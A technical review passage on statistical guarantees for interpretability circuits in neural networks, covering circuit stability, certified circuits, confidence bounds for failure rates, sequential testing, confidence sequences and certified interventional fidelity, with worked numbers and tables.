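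When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, the subject–verb circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Paraphrasing prompts had much less effect in Méloux and colleagues' work, perhaps because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit for a whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. If a circuit hypothesis is supposed to extend to new templates, the tester should hold out whole templates as well as individual sentences.

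Resampling also captures only part of the uncertainty. Across Mahale's combinations of settings, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Using the same sample of prompts reduced disagreement about the circuit's description by less than 0.1 percentage points, while using the same metric reduced it far more.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make resampling part of the discovery itself. They adapted randomised smoothing, a technique for proving that a classifier's answer survives small changes to its input. In their version, the input is the whole set of discovery examples, and the answer is whether a given component belongs to the circuit. The procedure can use any discovery method:

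1. Delete each example with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this many times and count the votes for each component. Anani and colleagues used 1,000 runs.
4. Include a component if the votes show, with an allowance for chance, that the method selects it with probability above a threshold τ. Exclude it if they show that the method omits it with probability above τ.
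5. Abstain on all other components, which leaves them out of the circuit too.

Whether a component is tested for inclusion or for exclusion depends on a separate batch of runs. Like using a fresh test sample, this avoids reusing the votes that suggested a verdict to confirm it.

The certificate limits what a change to the dataset can do. Suppose someone replaces r of the examples. With probability qʳ, a run deletes all r of them, and the replacement makes no difference to that run. Replacing them can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most 1 − qʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − qʳ) ≥ ½, which gives

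r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log q.

The same limit applies to adding and removing examples. For images, Anani and colleagues used q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One edit can lower a component's support by 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, and a second could bring it below 50%.

The theorem states that a component's verdict stays the same after the edits, but the proof establishes only that the majority stays on the same side. For example, a component whose support falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority, but a new run of the whole procedure would abstain on it and drop it from the circuit.

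Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier. They found a circuit for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 50 images per class. They then set everything outside each circuit to zero and measured how often the model still gave the right class. The percentages in brackets are the share of components in the circuit.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
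|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

Part of the gain comes from combining many runs, but the strict threshold also matters, because a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did clearly worse. The whole procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single discovery run because the program could reuse each image's scores.

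Anani and colleagues tested the ImageNet circuits on the same images they had used for discovery, so the ImageNet row is not a held-out result. They also reported each circuit at the size that scored best on the test data, which inflates the scores of both certified and ordinary circuits. On a different architecture, ViT-B/16, the two kinds differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

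The GPT-2 Small experiments did use held-out prompts. On the indirect-object task, the ordinary circuit reached 100% accuracy with 30% of the edges, and the certified circuit did so with 13%. When distracting clauses were added to the prompts, the ordinary circuit needed 80% of the edges to reach 99% accuracy, while the certified circuit reached 100% with 49%.

For the greater-than task, a circuit was certified against as many as 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. This required setting q to 0.99, so runs used one prompt on average, and about 37% used none. The certificate therefore applies to a vote among circuits found from a prompt or two, and does not show that a circuit found from all 100 prompts would survive 59 edits.

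### Stability and faithfulness

A program that returned the same 20 edges for every dataset would pass any test of robustness to dataset edits, even if those edges had nothing to do with the behaviour. Real methods can also be consistently wrong. With new datasets, Llama's subject–verb circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, the minimum Méloux and colleagues suggest, but disagreed with the network on 77% of examples.

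The certified circuits are another case. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the circuits are right 94% of the time, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. If the criterion is that both choose the same class, p is at least 0.87. The circuits' high accuracy is partly due to the test, because Anani and colleagues ran each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that chose that class for every image would score 100%. The circuits do not reproduce the network's behaviour on these images, though they may well contain the features that matter for recognising the class, as Anani and colleagues argue.

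Stable circuits can also pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for twelve combinations of network and task, and all twelve circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour in a patching test. But for Google's Gemma, zeroing everything outside the circuit gave scores that alone would suggest discovery had failed.

An unstable method can still return circuits that pass a test on held-out data. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on fresh draws of the same kind of data, the overlap between circuits averaged 0.39 in their largest network. Yet in every network with at least 160 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80% of the network's accuracy on held-out sequences. Changing the method can also change the circuit while barely affecting its error. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, one version of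 EAP-IG returned a single edge, with an error of 0.06, and another returned 21 other edges, with an error of 0.05.

A tester needs a fresh sample, but no evidence of stability, to claim that a particular circuit disagrees with the network at most 1% of the time. Calling it *the* circuit for the task also requires showing that other data and other reasonable methods produce much the same circuit. Resampling and voting use only the discovery data, so a tester can do both, fix the resulting circuit, and then draw a fresh sample to bound its failure rate.

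## Choosing a confidence bound and a sample size

After fixing the circuit and drawing the fresh sample, the tester counts k disagreements in n runs. The observed rate k/n estimates the failure rate p, but a sampled guarantee needs an upper limit on p that is wrong with probability at most δ. This limit depends heavily on the formula used. After 1,000 runs without a disagreement, one common formula gives a limit of 3.9%, another gives 0.3%, and the best-known one incorrectly gives zero.

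Researchers often skip this step. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of more than 400 published AI benchmark papers report any statistics. Some circuit researchers give an interval, but for a mean rather than a failure rate. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the network's average margin in favor of the right label was 0.55. The average margin for a 79-head circuit was 0.28 smaller, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.50 for the difference.

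### What a confidence level means

The 95% in "with 95% confidence, p is at most 0.003" describes the procedure used to compute the limit. If testers repeated that procedure many times with new samples, at least 95% of their limits would be correct. The statement doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is at most 0.003, because p is a fixed number for a given circuit and any one limit is either right or wrong.

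The difference matters most when few of the circuits under test are good. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 circuits, of which only 10 have p ≤ ε, and the test passes 80% of good circuits and 5% of bad ones. About eight good circuits and four or five bad ones will pass. More than a third of the passes are wrong, even though only 5% of bad circuits pass.

A tester who wants to state the probability that a claim is true has to start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. The result is a credible interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals. If every p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% credible limit of 0.3%, almost the same as the confidence limit. But a tester who has already seen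 many circuits with failure rates just above 0.3% should use a different prior and would get a higher limit. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid credible intervals in *What Are the Odds?* because they see no way to justify a prior for the systems they study.

The formulas below also assume that the runs are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several questions about the same passage, and found that intervals which ignored this grouping contained the true value too rarely. A circuit test has the same problem if it reuses sentences. Testing 30 interventions on each of 100 sentences gives 3,000 runs, but if failure depends mainly on the sentence, they provide little more information than 100 independent runs. The simplest remedy is to draw a new sentence and a new intervention for every run.

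### Three formulas for a failure rate

The **Wald interval** is the textbook formula. With p̂ = k/n, it is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve.

The formula fails near 0 and 1 because it estimates the variability of the runs from the sample itself. If the sample contains no disagreements, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width. With p = 0.001, this happens in 37% of samples of 1,000 runs, and the interval then contains only the wrong value 0. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it understates the problem near 0, where circuit testers hope their rate lies. The bootstrap has the same flaw,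 since resampling a sample with no disagreements can't produce any. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

The **Okamoto bound**, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, holds for every p and every n:

P(p̂ − p ≥ h) ≤ e^(−2nh²).

The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. An interval p̂ ± h is therefore wrong with probability at most δ if

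n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²).

For a half-width h of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. The bound is safe but wasteful, because its width does not depend on the sample results. It must be wide enough for p = ½, where yes-or-no results vary most. At p = 0.001, their standard deviation is about a sixteenth as large.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses the exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the failure rate u at which k or fewer disagreements in n runs would have probability exactly δ:

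Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

If the true p is above u, a count as low as the observed one had a probability below δ. The limit is therefore wrong with probability at most δ. The limit u is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which standard software can compute. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end.

Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed, so a tester can calculate in advance how many runs the worst case needs. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives 9,701 runs, about half of what the Okamoto bound requires.

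The advantage is much larger when disagreements are rare. The claim p ≤ ε needs only an upper limit, so the whole of δ can go to that side. For 1,000 runs, the upper limits at 95% confidence are:

| Disagreements | Wald | Okamoto | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 4.4% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 6.1% | 8.9% | 6.3% |

Statisticians disagree about whether Clopper–Pearson is too cautious. Bowyer and colleagues think it is, and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, another approximation based on the bell curve. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject the basic Wilson interval because it reaches the stated confidence only on average over all values of p. After 1,000 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.27%, and if p were just above that, the limit would fall below p 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. Clopper–Pearson avoids this small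 excess error and needs only about a tenth more runs to reach the same limit.

### Runs without a disagreement

If no run produces a disagreement, the Clopper–Pearson equation has a single term. The chance of n agreements in a row at failure rate u is (1 − u)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives

u = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs bound the failure rate at 0.3%. Bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, and plain sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures.

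Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs. At 99.9% confidence the limit is about 6.9/n, so cutting the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 1,000 takes 2.3 times as many runs, whereas making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

Circuit researchers have already used this calculation. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations of a step in 80,000 formulas, and their figure of 0.0000374 is 1 − 0.05^(1/80,000). For their votes on components, Anani and colleagues divided an error probability of 0.001 among 3,840 components. A unanimous vote in 1,000 runs therefore shows that the discovery method selects a component with probability at least (0.001/3,840)^(1/1,000), or 0.985.

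A test can also allow some disagreements. To establish p ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence, a tester needs:

| Disagreements allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The shortest test often rejects good circuits. A circuit with p = 0.001 passes the 299-run test 74% of the time and the 473-run test 92% of the time. A circuit with p = 0.005 also satisfies the claim, but it passes the 299-run test only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it needs about 2,550 runs with up to 17 disagreements allowed. The tester therefore needs a guess at p to choose the sample size, and can get one from a small pilot sample that is left out of the final test.

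The tester has to choose a row before sampling, because starting with 299 runs and moving on to 473 after a disagreement would give a bad circuit a second chance to pass. A tester who wants to stop whenever the tally looks good needs a confidence sequence instead.

### An audit of existing tools

Statistical model checking tools often get these formulas wrong. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 tools, calling a method sound if its interval coverage is at least the stated confidence level for every p, not just on average.

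| Task | Tools that offer it | Tools with a sound default |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs | 8 | 5 |
| Estimate a probability to a fixed precision | 10 | 2 |

Of the five sound tools in the first row, three used the Okamoto bound and two, COSMOS and UPPAAL's statistical model checker, used Clopper–Pearson. Both sound tools in the second row used the Okamoto bound. PRISM's default was an interval based on Student's t distribution, which is closely related to the Wald interval. The usual mistake in the second row was to recompute an interval after every run and stop once it was narrow enough.

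Budde and colleagues constructed a system in which most of the average reward (a number attached to each run) comes from a very large reward that occurs very rarely. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval for the mean contained the true value only about 39% of the time. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the large reward, this is because 500 runs miss it altogether 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), leaving no sign in the data that it exists.

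They chose that example to be difficult. They also tried the usual interval on 44 reward properties from a standard benchmark collection, with 1,000 runs for each interval and 5,000 repetitions. Coverage averaged 94.6%, with a low of 90.8%, and was significantly below 95% in 10 of the 44 cases. Coverage was worse, as low as 72.3%, when they stopped sampling once the interval was narrow enough. The usual interval is thus often only slightly wrong, but one cannot tell from the sample when it is badly wrong.

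For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, whether the tester fixes the number of runs, n, or calculates it from the required precision. For the mean of a score bounded between known limits a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with half-width (b − a)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at confidence 1 − δ. They recommend it for calculating n in advance, but once n is fixed they prefer the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, whose interval for the mean always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

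No formula can guarantee an interval for the mean of a score that has no known limits. Many circuit scores have no known limits, including the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers. Wu and colleagues measured how far a similar ratio was from its ideal value of 1. For one sentence, the distance was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 with a larger one. If one sentence in 1,000 were that far off, such sentences would add 0.08 to the mean distance, but most samples of 500 would contain none.

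Wu and colleagues found that these extremes mostly come from sentences where the ratio's denominator is near zero. The plain gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on such sentences. They measured behaviour as a difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, so the plain gap cannot exceed 2. Using this gap instead of the ratio removes the misleading extremes and provides the limits needed for a sound bound on the mean.

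### Bounding the bad tail of a score

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality spares the tester from having to choose a single cut-off for the failure rate. For every value x, let F(x) be the probability that a run scores at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of sampled runs that do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every x at once. On a graph, this is a band of constant height around the sample's curve. Δ is the same as Okamoto's half-width, but Okamoto's bound covers only one cut-off chosen in advance. With the band, a tester may look at the scores first and then report the failure rate at any cut-off, or at all of them.

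Of Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million sentence pairs, 5% had a divergence above 7.99 and 1% had one above 9.25. If the pairs were drawn independently, Δ is 0.00136 at 95% confidence. A circuit test could then report, with 95% confidence in both ranges together, that the true share above 7.99 is between 4.86% and 5.14% and the true share above 9.25 is between 0.86% and 1.14%.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, used the band to bound other quantities, including two measures of the tail:

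- A **quantile** is the value that a given share of runs do not exceed. The 95% quantile of a divergence is the level that only the worst 5% of runs go beyond.
- **Conditional value at risk** is the average over the tail, for example the mean score of the worst 5% of runs.

To bound a quantile from above, the tester adds Δ to its level and takes the sample quantile at that new level. With 1,000 runs, Δ is 0.043, so the upper limit for the 95% quantile is roughly the sample's 99.3% quantile, or about the eighth-worst score. The scores don't need to be bounded. But an upper limit for the 99% quantile would need a score beyond the worst in the sample, so 1,000 runs can't provide one. Getting Δ below 0.01 takes at least 18,445 runs.

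The zero-failure calculation needs far fewer runs for a single quantile chosen in advance. The chance that all of 299 runs fall below the true 99% quantile is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The worst of the 299 scores is therefore an upper limit for that quantile at 95% confidence.

Conditional value at risk does require a limit on how bad a score can be, because up to Δ of the probability may lie in cases worse than any the tester saw. Take the gap between the probabilities that the circuit and the network give to the right name, which is at most 1. With 10,000 runs, Δ is 0.0136. To bound the average of the worst 5%, the tester assumes that 1.36% of cases have the maximum gap of 1 and fills the remaining 3.64% with the worst scores in the sample. If those scores average 0.35, the limit is

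(0.0136 × 1 + 0.0364 × 0.35) / 0.05 = 0.53.

About half of this comes from cases that the sample may have missed. With a million runs, that part would shrink to 0.03.

Budde and colleagues tried the method on systems from the verification literature, including one with 17 billion states in which they counted random draws. They were interested in the low tail of that count. After 1,000 runs, they placed the 30% quantile between 10 and 11 draws and the average of the lowest 30% between 7.28 and 9.21. They could show only that the overall mean was at least 11.82, because the number of draws had no known maximum. Tail measures can be easier to bound than the mean when the good end of a score is unlimited.

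They also identify a difficulty with scores that take only a few values. If a score is 1 half the time and 2 the other half, its median is 1 by their definition, but any sound upper limit on the median stays at 2 however large the sample. A yes-or-no metric should therefore be summarized by a failure rate rather than a quantile.

Machine-learning researchers had derived similar tail bounds earlier. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) bounds a family of such measures for a predictor's losses, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses them to choose prompts for language models, for instance by limiting the average loss of the worst-off 15% of a population. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that bounds derived from a band around the whole distribution tend to overstate the risk, and describes tighter alternatives. These methods were developed for other uses, but they would be simple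 to apply to circuit scores because they need only scores from independent runs.

### Which bound for which metric

The easiest metric to bound is a yes-or-no verdict on each run. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) provides a good example to follow. It fixes a set of candidate answers for each prompt and records whether the circuit and the network rank the same answer first. The table assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

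| Circuit metric | Suitable bound | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Same first-ranked answer, yes or no | One-sided Clopper–Pearson; 1 − δ^(1/n) if every run agrees | Agreement on the answer can hide large differences in probability |
| Any score with a cut-off set in advance | The same, counting each run beyond the cut-off as a failure | The tester must not adjust the cut-off after seeing the scores |
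| Mean gap in probability | Hoeffding to plan n, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz to analyse the results | A good mean can hide a bad tail |
| KL divergence | A quantile, or failure rates at several cut-offs, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band | It has no maximum, so neither its mean nor the average of its worst cases has a guaranteed upper limit |
| Share of the logit difference recovered on each sentence | Clopper–Pearson on the share of sentences outside a stated range, such as 0.5 to 1.5 | Near-zero denominators cause some of the failures |
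| Average of the worst 5% of probability gaps | Conditional value at risk from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band | Δ must be well below 0.05, which takes many thousands of runs |

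## Stopping early, looking repeatedly and comparing many circuits

Nearly all the bounds so far assume that the tester fixes the sample size before the first run and tests a single circuit. In practice, people check the results as they come in, stop when they look convincing, and try several circuits before reporting one. With ordinary bounds, each of these habits raises the chance of a false claim above δ. Methods from sequential statistics allow these habits, but usually require some extra runs.

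### How repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a tester who wants to establish p ≤ 0.01 starts with the 299-run test, which allows no disagreements. If the circuit fails, the tester extends the sample to 473 runs with one disagreement allowed, then to 628 with two, and stops at the first pass. A circuit whose failure rate is just above 0.01 passes the first test about 5% of the time. The two extensions raise its overall chance of passing to about 9%.

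Further looks make this worse. If the tester recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run without ever stopping, the interval will eventually exclude the true p with probability one, because the observed rate's random swings shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a class of intervals that includes Clopper–Pearson.

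They also found the mistake in statistical model checking itself. They study Markov decision processes, in which a controller chooses an action at each step and chance then determines the next state. The usual methods sample the system, compute intervals for the unknown probabilities, and sample again if the result is too imprecise. Six of the seven earlier methods they list used the full δ in every round, which invalidates those methods' proofs of correctness.

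### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Younes and Simmons avoided this problem by using Abraham Wald's 1945 test, whose error limits account for repeated looks at the data. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, and is willing to accept either verdict if the true rate lies between them.

Take 1% as acceptable, 2% as unacceptable, and 5% as the limit on both kinds of error. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes the test as a running score, which here is the logarithm of

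(probability of the results so far if p = 2%) / (probability of the same results if p = 1%).

A disagreement is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. An agreement is slightly less likely at 2% (0.98 against 0.99), so it subtracts 0.01015. The tester accepts the 1% rate when the score falls to −ln(0.95/0.05) = −2.944, accepts the 2% rate when it rises to +2.944, and otherwise does another run.

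With no disagreements, the test accepts the lower rate after 291 runs. Each disagreement cancels the evidence from about 68 runs without one, so a circuit with three disagreements needs 498 runs in total to accept the lower rate. The test accepts the higher rate if five disagreements occur within the first 56 runs.

By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 440 runs on average if p is 0.5% and 850 if p is 1%. The average is highest, at about 1,230 runs, when p is in the middle of the indifference region. A fixed-length test with the same error limits takes about 1,570 runs whatever p is. A single sequential test can take longer than that because it has no maximum length, but Younes notes in *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification* that it ends with probability one.

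An acceptance gives the sampled guarantee only with ε = 0.02, even though the test "accepts 1%", because the 5% limit on false acceptance applies to circuits with p of at least 2%. For that guarantee alone, 149 clean runs would be enough. The test requires another 142 so that it can still accept a circuit after a disagreement.

Younes and Simmons print the test's acceptance rules the wrong way round, as do Legay and Delahaye. Code that follows these rules would accept the higher probability when the evidence strongly favors the lower one. Younes's slides give the correct rules. The test's thresholds are also approximate, so its error rates can exceed the chosen limits. In Legay and Delahaye's example, the limits were 20% and 10%, but the guaranteed bounds are only 22.2% and 12.5%. The error rates in simulation were 17.5% and 8.2%.

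A sequential test can work without the indifference region. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) gives one that keeps its error probability within a set limit however close the true value is to the threshold, which no fixed-length test can do. Sequential tests of this kind tend to run longer when the true value is closer to the threshold.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test decides between two rates chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop for any reason, or continue after a disappointing result, and report the latest interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

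The simplest construction spends δ a little at a time. The nth interval may be wrong with probability at most

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these allowances add up to δ over all n. If the tester puts δₙ into Hoeffding's formula, the half-width after 1,000 runs at 95% confidence is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a sample size fixed in advance.

Most of that loss comes from allowing for a thousand looks. Kueffner and colleagues show that a tester can instead fix a sparse schedule of looks and apply any valid interval at each. The tester might look after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 runs, and so on, allotting half of δ to the first look, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and a fraction 1/(i(i + 1)) to the ith. With Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 clean runs then bound the failure rate at 0.48% instead of 0.30%. But if the tester spaces the looks evenly and halves the share of δ each time, the intervals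 never narrow to the true value.

The other construction uses betting. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game for every candidate value m of the unknown mean. For a failure rate, let Bₜ be 1 if run t is a disagreement and 0 if it is an agreement. The player starts with one unit of money, and after n runs has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × ... × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m)).

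The stake λₜ may depend on earlier results but not on the result of run t, and a negative stake is a bet on agreement. If the true rate is m, the player's money neither grows nor shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this inequality as the basis of most, if not all, methods for constructing confidence sequences. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every m at which the player has turned one unit into 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

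Two of the tests already described are betting games against m = 0.02. In the zero-failure test, the player stakes everything on agreement, gains about 2% with each clean run, reaches 20 after 149 of them, and loses everything at the first disagreement. In Wald's test for 2% against 1%, the player stakes half as much, gains about 1% with each clean run, and loses half at each disagreement. Reaching 20 then takes 296 clean runs, five more than the earlier version of Wald's test needed, but the 5% limit on false acceptance becomes exact.

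Better betting strategies adjust their stakes as scores come in. If the scores vary little, large stakes are safe and the interval narrows quickly. Hoeffding's formula, by contrast, always allows for the most variable scores possible. One of Howard and colleagues' constructions lets researchers check results repeatedly and stop early, yet its intervals stay within twice the width of ordinary fixed-sample intervals as the sample grows by five orders of magnitude.

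Kueffner and colleagues built both constructions into a tool for Markov decision processes. It divides δ among all state-action pairs and maintains a confidence sequence for each. On average, it needed about a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method, though part of the reduction came from interleaving the sampling with the calculations instead of alternating between them. A circuit test is much simpler because it has only one unknown probability.

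### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee brought confidence sequences to interpretability in July 2026, under the name Certified Interventional Fidelity. The tester first writes the number to report as an expectation,

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with the input X drawn from D and the intervention I drawn from Π,

where Y is a score between 0 and 1. If Y records whether two networks disagree, θ is the failure rate p. In activation patching, Y is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores, which Asiaee clips to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping makes the bounds possible, but it also hides things. A patch that overshoots threefold counts as perfect, and one that makes the output worse counts the same as one that does nothing.

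#### Compressed digit recognisers

In the first experiment, Asiaee applied the swapping test to compressed networks that recognise MNIST digits. These networks kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. The table shows how many runs it took to certify agreement of at least 90% when each value was swapped with probability 0.1. "Soft" compression merges units with learned maps, and the variance method drops the units whose activations vary least.

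| Method and units kept | Estimated agreement | Runs, spending δ | Runs, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, 256 | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Soft, 256 | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random, 256 | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |
| Soft, 64 | 92.9% | over 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Variance, 128 | 91.7% | over 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Variance, 64 | 63.3% | never | never |

These are full sampled guarantees, with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The betting method took 252 runs to certify 95% agreement for the first network in the table and 342 for the second.

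The 64 runs in the first row are probably the minimum for this procedure, since the uncompressed network, which always agrees with itself, also needed 64. The minimum is this high because Asiaee caps the stakes at one half. The zero-failure test would need only 29 clean runs for the same claim. For the stricter claim that p ≤ 0.01, the capital formula gives about 600 clean runs under this cap, compared with 299 for the zero-failure test. A tester who expects very few disagreements would do better to allow larger stakes.

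At a swap probability of 0.5, Asiaee could certify only the uncompressed network at 90%. The best estimate for a compressed network was 68.9%, and a harsher kind of pruning gave 10.5%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Three ways of measuring disagreement gave overlapping intervals at swap probabilities up to 0.2. At 0.5, the yes-or-no measure gave a fidelity of 0.674 and a clipped KL divergence gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

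#### Steering the sample towards failures

Testers often want to sample interventions that look likely to fail more often, but a plain average of the scores would then estimate the wrong quantity. Asiaee draws 70% of interventions from Π and 30% from a second distribution that favors suspected weak points, then multiplies each score by the ratio of the intervention's probability under Π to its probability under the mixture. The weighted average still estimates θ under Π. No weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single run can dominate the result. The tester may revise the second distribution after every run, as long as they do so before seeing the next score.

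The method is valid, but it rarely saved runs in Asiaee's tests. For the network with 99.0% agreement, it doubled the cost of certification, from 64 runs to 131. A separate comparison used five random seeds:

| Sampling method | Median runs to show agreement is below 70% | Median runs to show agreement is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Π | 88 | 1,217 |
| Aimed at units with large outgoing weights | 201 | 1,708 |
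| Aimed at units involved in earlier failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that aimed sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity. This holds for the third row compared with the second, but plain sampling had the lowest median in both tasks. The results in the first column are close, given only five seeds, and the third method beat plain sampling on three of those seeds. But failures were common in that task, so random draws also found many of them.

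A tester who only wants to know whether *some* kind of input makes the circuit fail can drop the weights. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the claim that a system performs acceptably on every subgroup above a certain size. The auditor picks a subgroup, bets that the system does badly on it, observes one result, and picks again. If the auditor's capital reaches 1/δ, the auditor rejects the claim, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. Passing the audit is much weaker evidence for the claim than failing is against it, unless the auditor's strategy is bound to find a bad subgroup if one exists. The paper is about the outputs of AI systems, but a circuit auditor could use the same method. An obvious subgroup to bet on would be the sentences about kisses and necklaces on which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso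 saw the largest divergences.

#### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

Asiaee's patching test of the indirect-object circuit covered five versions of it. The betting method gave these results:

| Heads | Estimated mean recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

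Spending δ through Hoeffding's formula took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit. Within the limit of 2,000 runs, this method could not certify 0.90 for the two smallest circuits or 0.95 for any circuit.

The three-head circuit passes almost as quickly as the 13-head one because both mean scores are well above the 0.90 threshold. The number of runs depends on the distance between the mean score and the threshold, not on how much of the mechanism the circuit includes. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two circuits more clearly, but the separation still comes from the same 0.008 difference in mean recovery, and the seven-head circuit does worst of all.

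He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran a similar test and got a similar answer. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last word with those from a sentence that calls for the other name. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a set of three heads switched the answer more than 90% of the time, and no single head or pair among all 144 was enough to do so. More runs of this kind would not show whether the other ten heads in Asiaee's circuit matter, because testing them requires a Π that corrupts everything outside the circuit under test.

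#### Checking the coverage

Asiaee also measured interval coverage on the digit network, with 500 repetitions of up to 2,000 samples each. In the harshest version, the tester checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. The betting intervals still did what they promised:

| Stated confidence | Coverage with plain sampling | Coverage with aggressive checking |
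|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 93.0% |

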